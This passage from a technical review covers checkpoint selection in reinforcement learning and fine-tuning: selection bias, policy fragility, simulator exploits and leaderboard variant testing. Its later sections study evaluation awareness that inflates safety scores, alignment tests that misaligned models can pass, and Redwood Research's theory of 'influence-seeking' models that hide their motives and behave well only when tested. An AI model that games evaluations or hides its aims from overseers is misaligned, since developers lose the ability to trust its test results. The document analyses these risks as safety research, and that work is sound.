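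Picking once among saved checkpoints is less prone to this problem. Under the normal assumptions above, adding more candidates of the same average quality always raises the winner's expected true performance, although the bias grows too. That performance could fall only if the added candidates were worse on average, had noisier scores, or gained their scores in ways that don't carry over to new questions.

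### How feedback turns selection into construction

Reusing a test set is riskier when developers use each result to decide what to build next. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues demonstrated this in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), using data with nothing to learn. Each example had 10,000 random numbers and a random label, so no classifier could average more than 50% accuracy on new data. They used 10,000 examples for training and held out another 10,000.

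The procedure kept only the numbers that correlated with the label in the same direction in both the training set and the held-out set. It then combined the 500 with the strongest correlations in the training set into one classifier. This classifier scored over 63% on the held-out set but performed at chance on fresh data.

The procedure produced such a large error because it used the held-out set to check thousands of parts separately and then assembled the parts that passed. Picking one finished classifier could not have done this. With 10,000 examples, the standard error is 0.5 points, so the best of a million independent random classifiers would score only about 52.4%.

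Dwork and colleagues also tested a remedy called Thresholdout, which limits how much the developer learns from the held-out set. If a result is about the same on the training and held-out sets, the developer learns only that the two agree. Otherwise, Thresholdout returns the held-out result with random noise added. This prevented the overfitting in their experiment. In general, k bits of feedback can lead to at most 2ᵏ different next steps, so ten yes-or-no answers allow at most 1,024.

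### Selecting a policy versus training one

Gradient training also uses feedback to build a result from parts. Each step starts from the policy that the previous steps improved, so a behavior that first occurs rarely and by chance can become common.

Suppose a policy takes a useful action 0.1% of the time, and each PPO cycle makes the action 20% more likely, the usual clip limit. After 35 cycles, a small part of a typical run, the policy takes the action more than half the time. Real training is less regular, and it can reinforce the action only if the policy tries it. But picking a checkpoint can't make the action more common than it already is in the best available checkpoint.

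The difference is larger for behavior that needs several parts. If a policy needs ten independent skills, and each is present in 10% of checkpoints, only one checkpoint in ten billion has them all, so choosing from 20 is almost certain to miss it. Training can strengthen the skills one at a time if each raises the reward before the others are in place.

Russo and Zou also treat training as a choice, but from an enormous family of possible models. Under their theory, a linear classifier with 1,000 adjustable weights, trained on 10,000 examples, can contain up to about 4,800 bits of information about the training labels. This upper limit is more than 1,000 times the 4.3 bits in a choice among 20 checkpoints, but it applies to a simple classifier and is not a measurement of PPO.

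The distinction is less clear when a developer picks the best checkpoint, trains several new copies from it, and picks again. Ten rounds with 20 candidates each allow up to 43 bits of selection, and each round can build on the last. The evolution strategies that Ba and colleagues used on language models use a similar loop.

A single choice can't do this, but it can still have a large effect if training has already produced a checkpoint that behaves very differently from the rest. If just one of 20 checkpoints has learned a trick that raises its evaluation score well above the others, the 4.3 bits of selection from choosing one in 20 are enough to pick it.

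## Does picking by return favour fragile policies?

A fragile policy performs well as it is but gets much worse after a small change. Two policies can have similar returns and differ greatly in fragility, so picking the highest return does not reliably screen out fragile ones. It can even favour them when the test has few episodes or relies on a flawed simulator, but no published experiment appears to directly compare the fragility of chosen and unchosen PPO checkpoints.

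A policy can be fragile in three ways:

- **To a further update.** One more training update may ruin the policy. This does no harm if the developer freezes the weights, but it matters if training resumes from the checkpoint.
- **To small weight changes.** Developers often compress a network before deploying it, either by storing its weights with fewer bits (quantization) or by removing parts of it (pruning).
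- **To changes in the environment.** The real floor may be more slippery than the simulated one, or the real sensors noisier.

### The post-update return distribution

In *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) measured fragility to updates by making many copies of a policy, giving each copy one update from a different random batch of data, and recording the returns. These returns form the post-update return distribution.

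Suppose policy A returns 3,000 after every possible update. Policy B returns 3,300 after 90% of updates and 300 after the other 10%. Both average 3,000, but the standard deviation is 0 for A and 900 for B. Rahn and colleagues also measured the left-tail probability, which is the share of updates that leave the return below half its most common value. This probability is 0% for A and 10% for B.

The study covered 600 policies for the simulated ant, trained with PPO and two other methods, with 20 runs per method and 10 checkpoints per run. Each policy received 1,000 separate updates. Policies with similar average returns after these updates differed greatly in how much their returns varied, and for some, up to about 10% of updates led to unexpectedly poor returns. The simulator and the tested policies were deterministic, and every test began from the same position, so the variation came from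 the updates.

The failures were usually sudden. When the researchers examined policies from one of the other methods, they found that a failing copy typically moved just like a successful one until it made a misstep. In one pair of policies for the one-legged hopper, the fragile policy had an unstable, curved gait that was sometimes faster than the steadier policy's upright hop.

These comparisons match policies by their average return after an update, but a developer compares returns before any update. In the example, if each policy's current return is also its most common return after an update, B scores 3,300 and A scores 3,000, so the developer would pick B, the fragile one. Rahn and colleagues did not test whether this happens in practice.

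### Similar returns with a narrower spread

A change to PPO can make policies much less fragile to updates with little change in their returns. In *Moments Matter*, Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026) suspected that PPO becomes unstable when the critic's estimates correlate poorly with the returns of the updated policies. They trained PPO on four simulated robots with ten seeds each and measured this correlation over 10,000 updates per task.

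They then replaced the critic with one that predicts a distribution of returns, and lowered the advantage in states where that distribution had heavy tails, meaning extreme returns were relatively likely. The table shows the standard deviation of the post-update returns.

| Task | Correlation between critic and returns | Spread with PPO | Spread with the tail penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.49 | 106 | 77 |
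| HalfCheetah | 0.74 | 265 | 413 |
| Hopper | 0.50 | 234 | 58 |
| Walker2D | 0.20 | 799 | 196 |

In Walker2D, the penalty reduced the spread by 75% while returns stayed similar, so a developer looking only at returns would have missed the difference. In HalfCheetah, ordinary PPO was the steadiest of the five methods tested.

Jabs and colleagues take this as support for their explanation, because HalfCheetah also had the strongest correlation. But four tasks are too few to establish the pattern. Under ordinary PPO, Ant and Hopper had weaker correlations than HalfCheetah but narrower spreads, although reward scales differ between tasks. In Walker2D, using the new critic without the penalty increased the spread to 1,246.

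### Resuming training from the best scorer

If training will continue, the best checkpoint to start from may not be the one with the highest score. *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) describes models that learn to navigate screens, first by imitating examples and then by reinforcement learning. The model trained on one pass through the examples began reinforcement learning with a lower reward than models trained on up to five passes, but it learned faster and ended with the highest reward. As with the over-trained math model described earlier, the higher-scoring checkpoints were harder to improve, which is different from being easy to ruin with one bad update.

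Repeated selection can make this worse. Population-based training runs many copies of a network in parallel and regularly replaces low-scoring copies with altered versions of high-scoring ones. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) shows that when this method tunes the learning rate, it lowers the rate from the start because doing so improves the score immediately, whereas good hand-tuned schedules often keep the rate high for much of training. *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (2025) addresses this by comparing some groups of networks less often, which gives slower strategies time to improve the score.

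### Pruning and quantization

Small weight changes can badly hurt a language model's performance on tasks with many steps, because one wrong action early can spoil the whole task. In *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to shop on a simulated website. They compared ordinary reinforcement learning with three versions that added noise inside the network during training. The table shows the percentage of shopping tasks completed, averaged over three seeds.

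| Training method | Unchanged model | After 6-bit quantization | After pruning 20% of channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less noise in sensitive channels | 60.0 | 55.7 | 12.4 |
| No noise | 57.0 | 45.2 | 2.3 |
| Worst-case noise | 52.3 | 34.9 | 0.6 |
| Equal noise in all channels | 50.6 | 39.8 | 0.3 |

The channels here are units in the network's feed-forward layers, and the pruning method tries to remove the least important ones. The damage also depended on the task. On simulated household tasks, the same pruning reduced the success rate of the model trained without noise from 87.6% to 41.7%, while 6-bit quantization made almost no difference.

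In the shopping results, picking by the unchanged score would have selected the most robust method, so high scores and fragility don't always go together. But these results compare four training methods, and the pattern could be different among checkpoints from one run.

Evidence on checkpoints comes from language models, where those that predicted text better were often more fragile. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained small models on different amounts of text, then added the same amount of random noise to their weights. Models with more training predicted text better before the noise but lost more accuracy from it. Beyond a certain amount of training, they did worse after the noise than models with less training, and this reversal came sooner with larger noise.

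Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, measured the damage from quantization at hundreds of checkpoints from published training runs. In one 3-billion-parameter model, the damage changed little over trillions of tokens at a constant learning rate, then rose sharply when the learning rate fell, just as the model's predictions were improving. In their own smaller runs, models trained on 10 to 100 billion tokens had similar damage once the learning rate had fallen, which suggests the learning-rate schedule mattered more than the amount of data. Averaging the weights of several models reduced the damage.

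This is the closest evidence that picking by score can favour fragile checkpoints, because the score and the sensitivity to quantization rose together within one run. Many PPO runs also lower the learning rate to zero, so their last checkpoints might have the same weakness, but neither team tested PPO.

The best-scoring checkpoint can still be the right choice even if it is more fragile. Suppose one checkpoint has a prediction error of 3.00 that quantization raises by 1%, and another has an error of 2.80 that quantization raises by 4%. After quantization the errors are 3.03 and 2.91, so the second checkpoint is still better even though its error rises more. A developer who plans to compress the policy can compare the compressed versions directly.

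*Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) measured how much random weight noise small control policies could take before they no longer solved their tasks. Among checkpoints that had solved the task, those trained with evolution strategies typically tolerated 2.2 to 5.7 times as much noise as those trained with PPO, depending on the measure. One likely reason is that evolution strategies improve a policy by scoring randomly altered copies of it, so they favor weights that still work after small changes. PPO and a checkpoint's ordinary test score don't directly reward this tolerance.

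### From weight changes to changes in the environment

Fragility to weight changes and fragility to the environment are related, because a small weight change affects the return by changing the policy's actions. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a policy whose return barely changes when its weights shift also tolerates small changes to its actions. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) cites an experiment by Lee and Yoon in which such policies coped better with disturbances to actions, states and rewards. The proof covers only small action changes, so it does not guarantee that a policy will cope with a large change in its environment, such as a very different floor.

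A standard test can also miss the damage from compression. *Think Before You Distill* (2026) reports that quantized robot policies performed well under standard conditions but succeeded less often than the original policies when the environment changed. But in *Learning Quantized Continuous Controllers for Integer Hardware* (2025), controllers quantized during training matched or outperformed full-precision ones when their sensor readings were very noisy.

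### Policies that exploit a simulator

Selection can favor fragile policies when the test environment differs from the real one, because some policies score well only by relying on the difference. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call the resulting overestimate the simulation optimization bias. Suppose a developer draws n simulators at random from the range of conditions a robot might meet. Let Ĵₙ be a policy's average return in those simulators and J its average over the whole range. The bias is

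E[max Ĵₙ] − max J

where each maximum is over all available policies and E is the average over possible draws of simulators. The bias is never negative.

For example, suppose a robot will walk on grippy and slippery floors equally often. A fast gait earns 4,000 on a grippy floor and 1,000 on a slippery one, for an average of 2,500. A careful gait earns 3,000 on both. If the developer tests both gaits on one random floor, the fast gait wins with 4,000 half the time, and the careful gait wins with 3,000 otherwise. The winning score averages 3,500, but the best true average is 3,000, so the bias is 500. With two random floors, the fast gait wins only if both are grippy, so the bias falls to 250.

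Running more episodes reduces the selection bias that comes from having too few. But more episodes on the same grippy floor would only confirm that the fast gait is better there, so the developer has to vary the floor.

Muratore and colleagues tested this on two real devices, one that balances a ball on a plate and one that balances a pole on a cart. Policies trained with PPO in a single simulator solved the simulated tasks, but on the real devices they succeeded in only two ball trials and no pole trials. Policies trained in many varied simulators usually worked.

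The researchers also used the bias to decide when to stop training. Their method trains a candidate policy in one set of random simulators, then continues training copies of it in new sets. If the copies do much better than the candidate in the new simulators, the candidate was too specialized, and the method starts again with more simulators. It stops when the gap is small with high confidence.

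A flawed simulator can also make a comparison between finished policies almost useless. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, tested nine navigation models in a real laboratory and in a simulated copy of it. The correlation between success in the two settings was only 0.18. Some models had learned to take shortcuts by sliding along simulated walls, whereas the real robot stopped when it hit a wall. When the researchers tuned the simulator's settings to maximize this correlation, it rose to 0.844, though part of the improvement could be selection bias.

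Picking a checkpoint by its score can work well when the simulator is good. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) tested successive checkpoints of robot policies in simulation and reality. One toy-packing policy's success rate peaked at 5,000 training iterations in both settings and had dropped a lot by 7,000, so picking by simulated score would have found the right checkpoint.

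### When would the top scorer be more fragile?

Short tests favor policies that usually do very well but sometimes fail. Suppose a developer has 20 checkpoints. Ten are steady and always return 3,500. The other ten are erratic, returning 4,000 in 80% of episodes and 0 in the rest, so their true average is 3,200. The table shows what happens if episodes are independent.

| Episodes per checkpoint | Chance that a given erratic checkpoint outscores the steady ones | Chance that the winner is erratic |
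|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 98% |
| 50 | 10% | 66% |
| 500 | Almost zero | Almost zero |

With five episodes, an erratic checkpoint can be picked just because it didn't fail in any of them, and at least one of the ten almost certainly won't fail. With 500 episodes, failures lower the erratic checkpoints' averages, so the developer picks a steady one. *For SALE* (2023) chooses by the worst return instead of the average, which also counts against erratic policies.

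An erratic policy is not always fragile, but a robot that is always close to falling is likely to be both. More test episodes reveal its fragility only if they include the disturbances that make it fall. If every episode starts from nearly the same position on a perfectly even floor, a fast, unstable gait can still have the highest average return over 500 episodes.

The best checkpoint's score may have been high by chance, as can happen on a plateau, so a drop in performance just after it does not prove that the checkpoint was fragile.

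Echevarrieta and colleagues compared selection rules by the returns of the chosen policies, not by their fragility. To separate fragility from performance, researchers could take the checkpoint that scored highest over five episodes in each of many runs and pair it with an unchosen checkpoint from the same run that has the same true return, measured over several hundred new episodes. They could then apply the same range of updates, weight noise and floor changes to both. If the chosen checkpoints lost more return on average, selection would be favouring fragile policies even among those that perform equally well.

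## Does picking by return favour behaviour specific to the evaluation?

Picking the checkpoint with the highest score favors anything that raises the score, including behavior that works only in the evaluation. The effect can be large if some checkpoints have such behavior and others don't. Its size in practice is unknown, because no published experiment appears to have compared chosen and unchosen checkpoints in real use.

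### Four checkpoints with a trick

Suppose a developer has 20 checkpoints of a language model, each with a true success rate of 50% in use. Four of them list several possible answers, and the automatic checker accepts a list if any answer in it is right. This adds 5 points to their evaluation score but doesn't help users.

A developer who picks a checkpoint at random gets one with the trick 20% of the time, but always gets one by picking the top score if the scores have no noise. The table adds results for noisy tests, assuming independent, normally distributed errors.

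| How the developer picks | Chance of getting the trick |
|---|---|
| At random | 20% |
| Top score on 36 problems | 44% |
| Top score on 500 problems | 96% |
| Top score without noise | 100% |

A longer test reduces selection bias, but it also measures the trick's extra 5 points more accurately, so a checkpoint that uses the trick is more likely to be picked. Retesting that checkpoint on new problems of the same kind doesn't reveal the trick, since it works on those too.

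Real differences in quality between checkpoints weaken the effect. If their true success rates varied with a standard deviation of 10 points, even selection with a noise-free test would pick a checkpoint with the trick only about 39% of the time, because a good checkpoint without it would often score higher.

In this example the trick only inflates the reported score. It does more damage when it hides a weakness. If the checkpoint with the trick were 3 points worse in actual use than the others, it would still score 2 points higher on the evaluation, so the developer would pick the worst checkpoint.

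### Do checkpoints from one run differ in this way?

The choice of checkpoint matters only if evaluation-specific behavior varies between checkpoints. In *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026) found such variation in an open language model whose developers release checkpoints from every stage of training. They tested ten checkpoints from its reinforcement-learning stage on 444 prompts from five safety benchmarks, most of them harmful requests that the model should refuse. An AI judge then checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test.

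The share of responses that mentioned this rose by a factor of 2 to 2.5 on one benchmark and about 1.5 on average. It rose unevenly, but with similar ups and downs across the benchmarks, which suggests real differences between checkpoints and not just noise.

Such differences can inflate a safety score. Bharadwaj and Kirk cite an earlier study by the research company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute, *Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety*. In that study, models mentioned a possible test in about 3% to 6% of responses, and they refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often in those responses than in the rest.

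With these figures, the effect on checkpoint selection would be small. Even with a gap of 18 points, a rise from 3% to 6% in the share of responses that mention a possible test adds about half a point to the refusal rate, which is usually less than the noise in a test with 500 questions. The effect would be larger in a run like o3's, where such mentions rose much more. It could also be larger if models recognize tests without mentioning it.

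Part of the gap in refusals comes from the prompts, because an obviously harmful request can make a model both more suspicious and more likely to refuse. Bharadwaj and Kirk therefore also compared responses to the same prompt. The gap seemed to grow during reinforcement learning, but it varied a lot between checkpoints.

### The case for using a test only to choose

In 2025, the AI safety researcher Matt MacDermott argued that choosing between models with a test is very different from training models to pass it. His argument is about alignment, which here means that a model pursues the goals its developers intended. It has three premises:

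1. Developers have many ideas for training an aligned model, but a random idea works only 10% of the time.
2. They have a test that is right 90% of the time for both kinds of model, so 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail.
3. The test is easy to get around. For any misaligned model that fails, a small change to its weights would produce a misaligned model that passes.

Suppose the developers change the training objective to penalize failing the test. Training can then avoid the penalty by making the small change described in the third premise. Every model passes, but still only about 10% are aligned. MacDermott notes that this outcome is likely but not certain, because it depends on the path training takes.

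Now suppose they train without the test and use it once at the end. If the model fails, they discard it and start again with another random idea. Out of 100 models, 10 are aligned and 9 of those pass. The other 90 are misaligned, and 9 of those also pass. Half of the models that pass are therefore aligned. In general, the odds that a passing model is aligned are

odds before the test × (pass rate of aligned models / pass rate of misaligned models)

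With these numbers, odds of 1 to 9 become 1 to 1. The developers need to train 5.6 models on average to get one that passes.

MacDermott compares this to looking for a French speaker by asking people to translate a sentence. Most strangers you stop in the street who can translate it speak French, but if you put up a poster offering a large prize for the translation, people will look it up.

The argument is compatible with the trick example. A misaligned model that passes the test has evaluation-specific behavior, and discarding the failures raises the share of such models from 9% to 50%. It also raises the share of aligned models that pass by the same amount. In the trick example, no checkpoint was truly better than the others, so selection could favor only the trick.

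### Does the argument apply to checkpoints?

MacDermott's argument assumes that every candidate comes from an independently chosen training idea. Checkpoints from one run are much more alike. Suppose all 20 checkpoints in a run are aligned or all 20 are misaligned, but each passes or fails the test independently. In a misaligned run, at least one checkpoint will pass 88% of the time. If the developer keeps a checkpoint that passed, it has only an 11% chance of being aligned, barely above the original 10%. If the developer instead tested only the last checkpoint and discarded the whole run if it failed, a checkpoint that passed would still have a 50% chance of being aligned.

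Different training ideas can also succeed or fail together. Suppose there is a 10% chance that alignment is easy and every idea works, and a 90% chance that it is hard and none does. If the first model passes the test, it has a 50% chance of being aligned. If it fails, the chance that any idea works drops to about 1%. A developer who keeps trying until a model passes will eventually get one whether alignment is easy or hard, so the final model is aligned only 10% of the time.

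Developers also usually pick the candidate with the highest score, whereas MacDermott's test has a pass mark. Suppose ten candidates score above a pass mark of 80. Nine are good models with scores between 85 and 92, and one uses a trick to score 99. Choosing at random among the ten gives a 10% chance of picking the model that uses the trick, while choosing the highest score always picks it.

Finally, developers use the scores of earlier models to decide what to train next, so later candidates are no longer random draws. MacDermott acknowledges this but argues that the process is still much closer to random sampling than gradient training is, and that overfitting to a validation score is a much smaller problem in practice.

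*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* shows how large the problem can become when the test has few questions. In its experiments, language models rewrote their own instructions for classification and math tasks. Each round produced four rewrites, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current instructions on a fixed set of questions. After the first round, most rewrites made performance worse, so the loop had many chances to accept one that scored well by luck.

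With 16 questions in the fixed set, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 other questions. With 256 questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points. The gains measured with 16 questions were also too high for two established tools for improving prompts, by 26 points for GEPA and 7 for MIPROv2. These figures measure overfitting to particular questions, but not tricks that work on all questions of the same kind, because those would raise both scores equally.

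### When choosing helps little or training helps more

MacDermott concedes that the benefit is small if aligned models are rare and the test is weak. If 1% of models are aligned and they pass twice as often as misaligned ones, discarding the models that fail raises the share of aligned models only to 2%. Five such tests with independent errors would raise it to 24%, but a model that behaves well whenever it recognizes a test might pass all five.

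A test can make the outcome worse. Suppose 10% of models are aligned, and a test passes models that admit few mistakes. If 30% of aligned models and 60% of misaligned ones pass, discarding the models that fail lowers the aligned share to about 5%.

A reply to MacDermott argues that training on the test is sometimes better than saving it for the end, because it can raise the share of models that are aligned. If developers train on the test early, before a model can fake good behavior, the model may develop better goals that last. Suppose this raises the aligned share to 60%, but every misaligned model also learns to pass. The test then no longer separates aligned models from misaligned ones, but 60% is still better than the 50% from using the test only at the end. If early training raised the share only to 30%, saving the test for the end would be better.

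A developer who has the budget for only one training run, and will deploy the model even if it fails the test, gains nothing by saving the test for the end. In that case, training on the test is better if it increases the share of aligned models at all.

These percentages are invented for illustration. The arguments show that developers would need to know how common aligned models are and how often aligned and misaligned models pass, but nobody has measured these rates for real training runs.

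### Private variants on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, a public website, provides evidence about choosing among real models. Users enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models, and vote for the better answer. The site converts the votes into a score for each model, and a model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of their direct comparisons.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some companies tested many private variants on Chatbot Arena and could choose which one to publish. In the month before releasing Llama 4, Meta tested 27 variants on the main leaderboard, or 43 counting the image leaderboard. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models also compete on Chatbot Arena.

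The paper then tests how much a company could gain by submitting more than one variant. Two identical copies of one model scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. In a simulation, picking the best of 20 variants raised the score by about 50 points, but a summary in the paper gives a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants.

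LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, says in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the scores of the identical copies were within the expected margin of error. It also objects that the size of the simulated gain depends on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants' scores differ. In its own analysis, picking the best of 50 variants after 3,000 votes raised the score by only about 11 points, and this advantage disappears as new votes come in.

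The two estimates measure different things. The operators explain in *Feedback on Figure 7* that they simulated identical variants, so their 11 points come entirely from luck, while the larger estimate also includes real differences between variants. They see no problem with those differences, because they think a leaderboard should help companies find their best model. If more than 10 variants had been tested in parallel, they also planned to label a model's score "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 new votes.

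Collecting new votes corrects for luck, but not for behavior that wins votes without making the model more useful elsewhere. If one of 27 variants had a chattier style that voters liked, it would keep its advantage however many people voted. That style would be a real improvement only if the model's other users wanted it too.

An experiment by Singh and colleagues, who fine-tuned a model on different mixtures of data, suggests that behaviour specific to an evaluation exists. When they increased the share of Chatbot Arena conversations from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. LMArena replies that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses an AI judge, so the result doesn't show the same gain with human voters. The experiment also measured the effect of training, not of choosing a variant.

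The other finding concerns Maverick, a Llama 4 model that reached second place on the leaderboard. The 2025 press article *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* reports that Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed from the one available to users. The leaderboard score therefore did not describe the model in use. But because Meta had deliberately tuned that version for conversation, we can't tell how much of its score came from choosing among variants.

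### Could selection favor certain motives?

A language model might also score well in an evaluation because it aims to be selected. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, has developed this theory in several essays, but no experiment has tested whether choosing between checkpoints favours models with this aim.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* treats a motive as a pattern in the network that favors actions expected to lead to some outcome. Training strengthens the patterns that lead to high reward. Developers then test the model and decide whether to deploy it, so a pattern can affect deployed behavior only if the model containing it passes those tests. The theory predicts that motives become more common if they lead to behavior that earns high reward in training and gets the model through testing.

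A model that cares only about reward is easy to catch in theory. Developers could truthfully offer it a high reward for doing something harmful. It would accept, even if the developers then discarded it. A model that aims to be deployed, which Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* calls an influence-seeker, would refuse. So would a model that wants to be deployed for the sake of some other long-term goal.

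Suppose a developer has 20 candidate models. Ten have the intended motives, eight are reward-seekers and two are influence-seekers. The test catches all eight reward-seekers and no other models. Of the 12 that remain, 83% have the intended motives, up from 50%, and 17% are influence-seekers, up from 10%. The test has helped a lot, but all the remaining misaligned models are influence-seekers, which it can't detect. If none of the 20 had the intended motives, every model that passed would be an influence-seeker.

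Redwood Research argues that keeping evaluations out of the training data does not fully solve this. If developers keep changing the training process until the evaluations look good, they may settle on a process that produces models that hide their motives. Researchers at OpenAI are similarly concerned that turning misbehavior caught in use into new evaluations, and then working to improve the scores, could repeatedly favor models that misbehave only when nobody is monitoring them.

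The theory applies only to models that understand how developers test and select them. A simulated walking robot cannot recognise an evaluation, although it can still exploit a flaw in the simulator. The theory also requires candidates with different motives. The growth of reward-seeking during o3's training suggests that motives can differ between checkpoints from one run, but they may differ little among 20 checkpoints.

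Redwood's essays also describe limits to their argument. Current models are far from maximizing reward, and much of their behavior still comes from pretraining. They may also fail to recognize when they are being tested, so a model motivated to get deployed could reveal that motive during a test. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* adds that the theory leaves out how a model's reflection might change its motives, which could matter more than selection.

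### An experiment that would show the effect

To measure the effect, researchers could take many training runs and choose the top-scoring checkpoint from each. They would pair it with a random checkpoint from the same part of the run, so that the comparison doesn't include barely trained policies. They would then test both on the questions used to choose, on new questions of the same kind, and in real use. The results might look like this:

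| Where the researchers test both checkpoints | Average lead of the chosen one |
|---|---|
| Questions used to choose | 9 points |
| New questions of the same kind | 6 points |
| Real use | 1 point |

In this example, 3 of the 9 points are luck, because they disappear on new questions. Another 5 come from behavior that helps on that kind of question but not in actual use, and 1 is a real improvement. If the leads had a standard deviation of 10 points across runs, their average over 100 runs would have a standard error of 1 point, small enough to detect a 5-point effect.

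The researchers have to define success in use the same way as in the evaluation, such as the share of tasks completed correctly, but measure it with a method that doesn't share the evaluation's flaws. If the same automatic checker scored the answers in use, the trick of listing several answers would look like a real improvement.

Existing experiments cover parts of this design. Chang and colleagues compared chosen checkpoints with the final checkpoint on questions that weren't used to choose them. *Checkpoint Selection and Evaluation in EEG Emotion Recognition* (2026), a study of models that recognize emotions from brain signals, chooses checkpoints on one set of recordings, scores them on another, and then swaps the two sets. It also varies the number of candidate checkpoints from 1 to 80. If the gap between evaluation and use grew with the number of candidates, that would be good evidence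 that selection caused the gap.

*Credit Where It Matters* (2026), which trains agents to use the command line, picks the checkpoint with the highest success rate on validation tasks and reports that checkpoint's results on a separate benchmark, Terminal-Bench. Testing on a separate benchmark can reveal a trick that works only on the validation tasks, but it would not reveal one that also works on the benchmark and fails for users.

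Companies rarely publish the checkpoints they reject, so outsiders usually can't do the full comparison. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that outside evaluators work inside AI companies and examine training runs, the final checkpoint and the model in use. If they could also examine the rejected checkpoints, they could check whether the chosen one loses more of its lead once in use than a randomly picked one does.

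## How should a checkpoint be chosen?

Testing several checkpoints and keeping the best one helps most when performance has fallen a lot during training. If the checkpoints are about equally good, the choice makes little difference, and a developer who relies on a small test can pick a checkpoint worse than the last one. Either way, the developer needs fresh data to measure the chosen checkpoint's performance.

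### When does testing find a better policy?

Echevarrieta and colleagues compared the last, train and validation rules in pairs across their 210 PPO runs. The table shows how often one rule chose a policy with a higher true return than the other, excluding ties. The columns group the results by degradation, meaning how far the latest policy had fallen below the best one so far.

| Comparison | Low degradation (below 0.25) | Middle | High (0.75 or more) |
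|---|---|---|---|
| Validation beats last | 66% | 95% | 100% |
| Validation beats train | 75% | 88% | 92% |
| Train beats last | 44% | 61% | 80% |

The 100% follows partly from the definition of degradation. When degradation is high, the latest policy performs far worse than the best one, so almost any good earlier policy beats it. The comparison at low degradation is more informative, where the validation rule still won two-thirds of the time.

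A win can be very small, so the researchers also measured what they call selection accuracy:

(chosen − worst) / (best − worst)

Selection accuracy compares the chosen policy's return with the best and worst returns in the run. If the worst policy returns 0, the best 4,000 and the chosen one 3,600, selection accuracy is 0.9. For the validation rule, "best" includes policies that the run could have reached if the testing time had been spent on training, so the measure accounts for the training time lost to testing.

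Median selection accuracy was above 0.75 in 61 of 63 combinations of rule, task and training phase, so all three rules usually recovered most of the achievable return. The last and train rules each had one much worse result early in training.

These results may slightly overstate how well the validation and train rules perform. The researchers chose the settings for both by searching for the highest selection accuracy, the same measure they then reported, while the last-checkpoint rule has no settings to tune. They also did not test how robust the chosen policies were.

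Surprisingly, the search for settings found that five test episodes per policy worked better than larger numbers, because the researchers had capped the total amount of testing. With more episodes per policy, fewer policies can be tested, and the rule is more likely to skip a good one.

### Selection in fine-tuning

The benefit is less clear in supervised fine-tuning, where checkpoints from one run tend to be similar. Chang and colleagues chose checkpoints using selection sets of different sizes and compared each choice with the last checkpoint on separate test questions. The full selection sets had 305 to 313 math examples and 1,024 commonsense questions. The table shows the average gain over the last checkpoint in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

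| How they chose | Math (60 runs) | Commonsense (12 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score on 32 questions | −0.31 | −0.78 |
| Highest score on the full set | +0.01 (−0.33 to 0.35) | +0.09 (−0.06 to 0.22) |
| Lowest loss on the full set | −0.70 (−1.37 to −0.09) | −0.96 (−1.38 to −0.26) |

The first row follows from the published gain with the full set and the published improvement from 32 questions to the full set. Using more questions clearly improved the choice, but only enough to match keeping the last checkpoint. The intervals in the second row include zero, so selection might still help or hurt slightly.

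Choosing a checkpoint by loss did worse than not choosing at all. Loss measures how much probability the model gives to the words of a reference answer, while the score measures whether the model's own answer is right. A developer who wants right answers should therefore choose the checkpoint by score.

### Peak scores and fixed budgets

Selection can also affect comparisons between training methods. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) compares four ways of deciding where to branch a language model's reasoning during reinforcement learning. It uses three models and two subjects, math and programming, for a total of 24 training runs. The main results come from the checkpoint with the highest average score in each run.

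The paper also recalculates the scores under two other rules. One takes the best checkpoint separately for each benchmark, so a single row of results can combine scores from three different checkpoints. The other uses a fixed number of training steps for every run in a group.

Taking the best checkpoint for each benchmark raised the average by 1.98 points for the existing methods and 1.71 for the paper's own, compared with the fixed number of steps. It raised the average by 0.52 points compared with the single best checkpoint. These figures imply that choosing the single best checkpoint added about 1.3 points over the fixed number of steps.

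One of the new methods had the highest math average for all three models under every selection rule, so the choice of checkpoint did not create that result. But some smaller differences disappeared when the rule changed. On one model, the two new methods scored 23.3 and 22.2 at their best checkpoints, but both scored 21.2 at the fixed number of steps.

The 1.3 points could be a real benefit of avoiding later, worse checkpoints, or they could be luck, because the same questions were used both to choose the checkpoint and to score it. Testing the chosen checkpoints on new questions would help separate the two. But the math runs for two of the three models saved no checkpoints, so nobody can retest those results.

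### Fixing the rule and separating the questions

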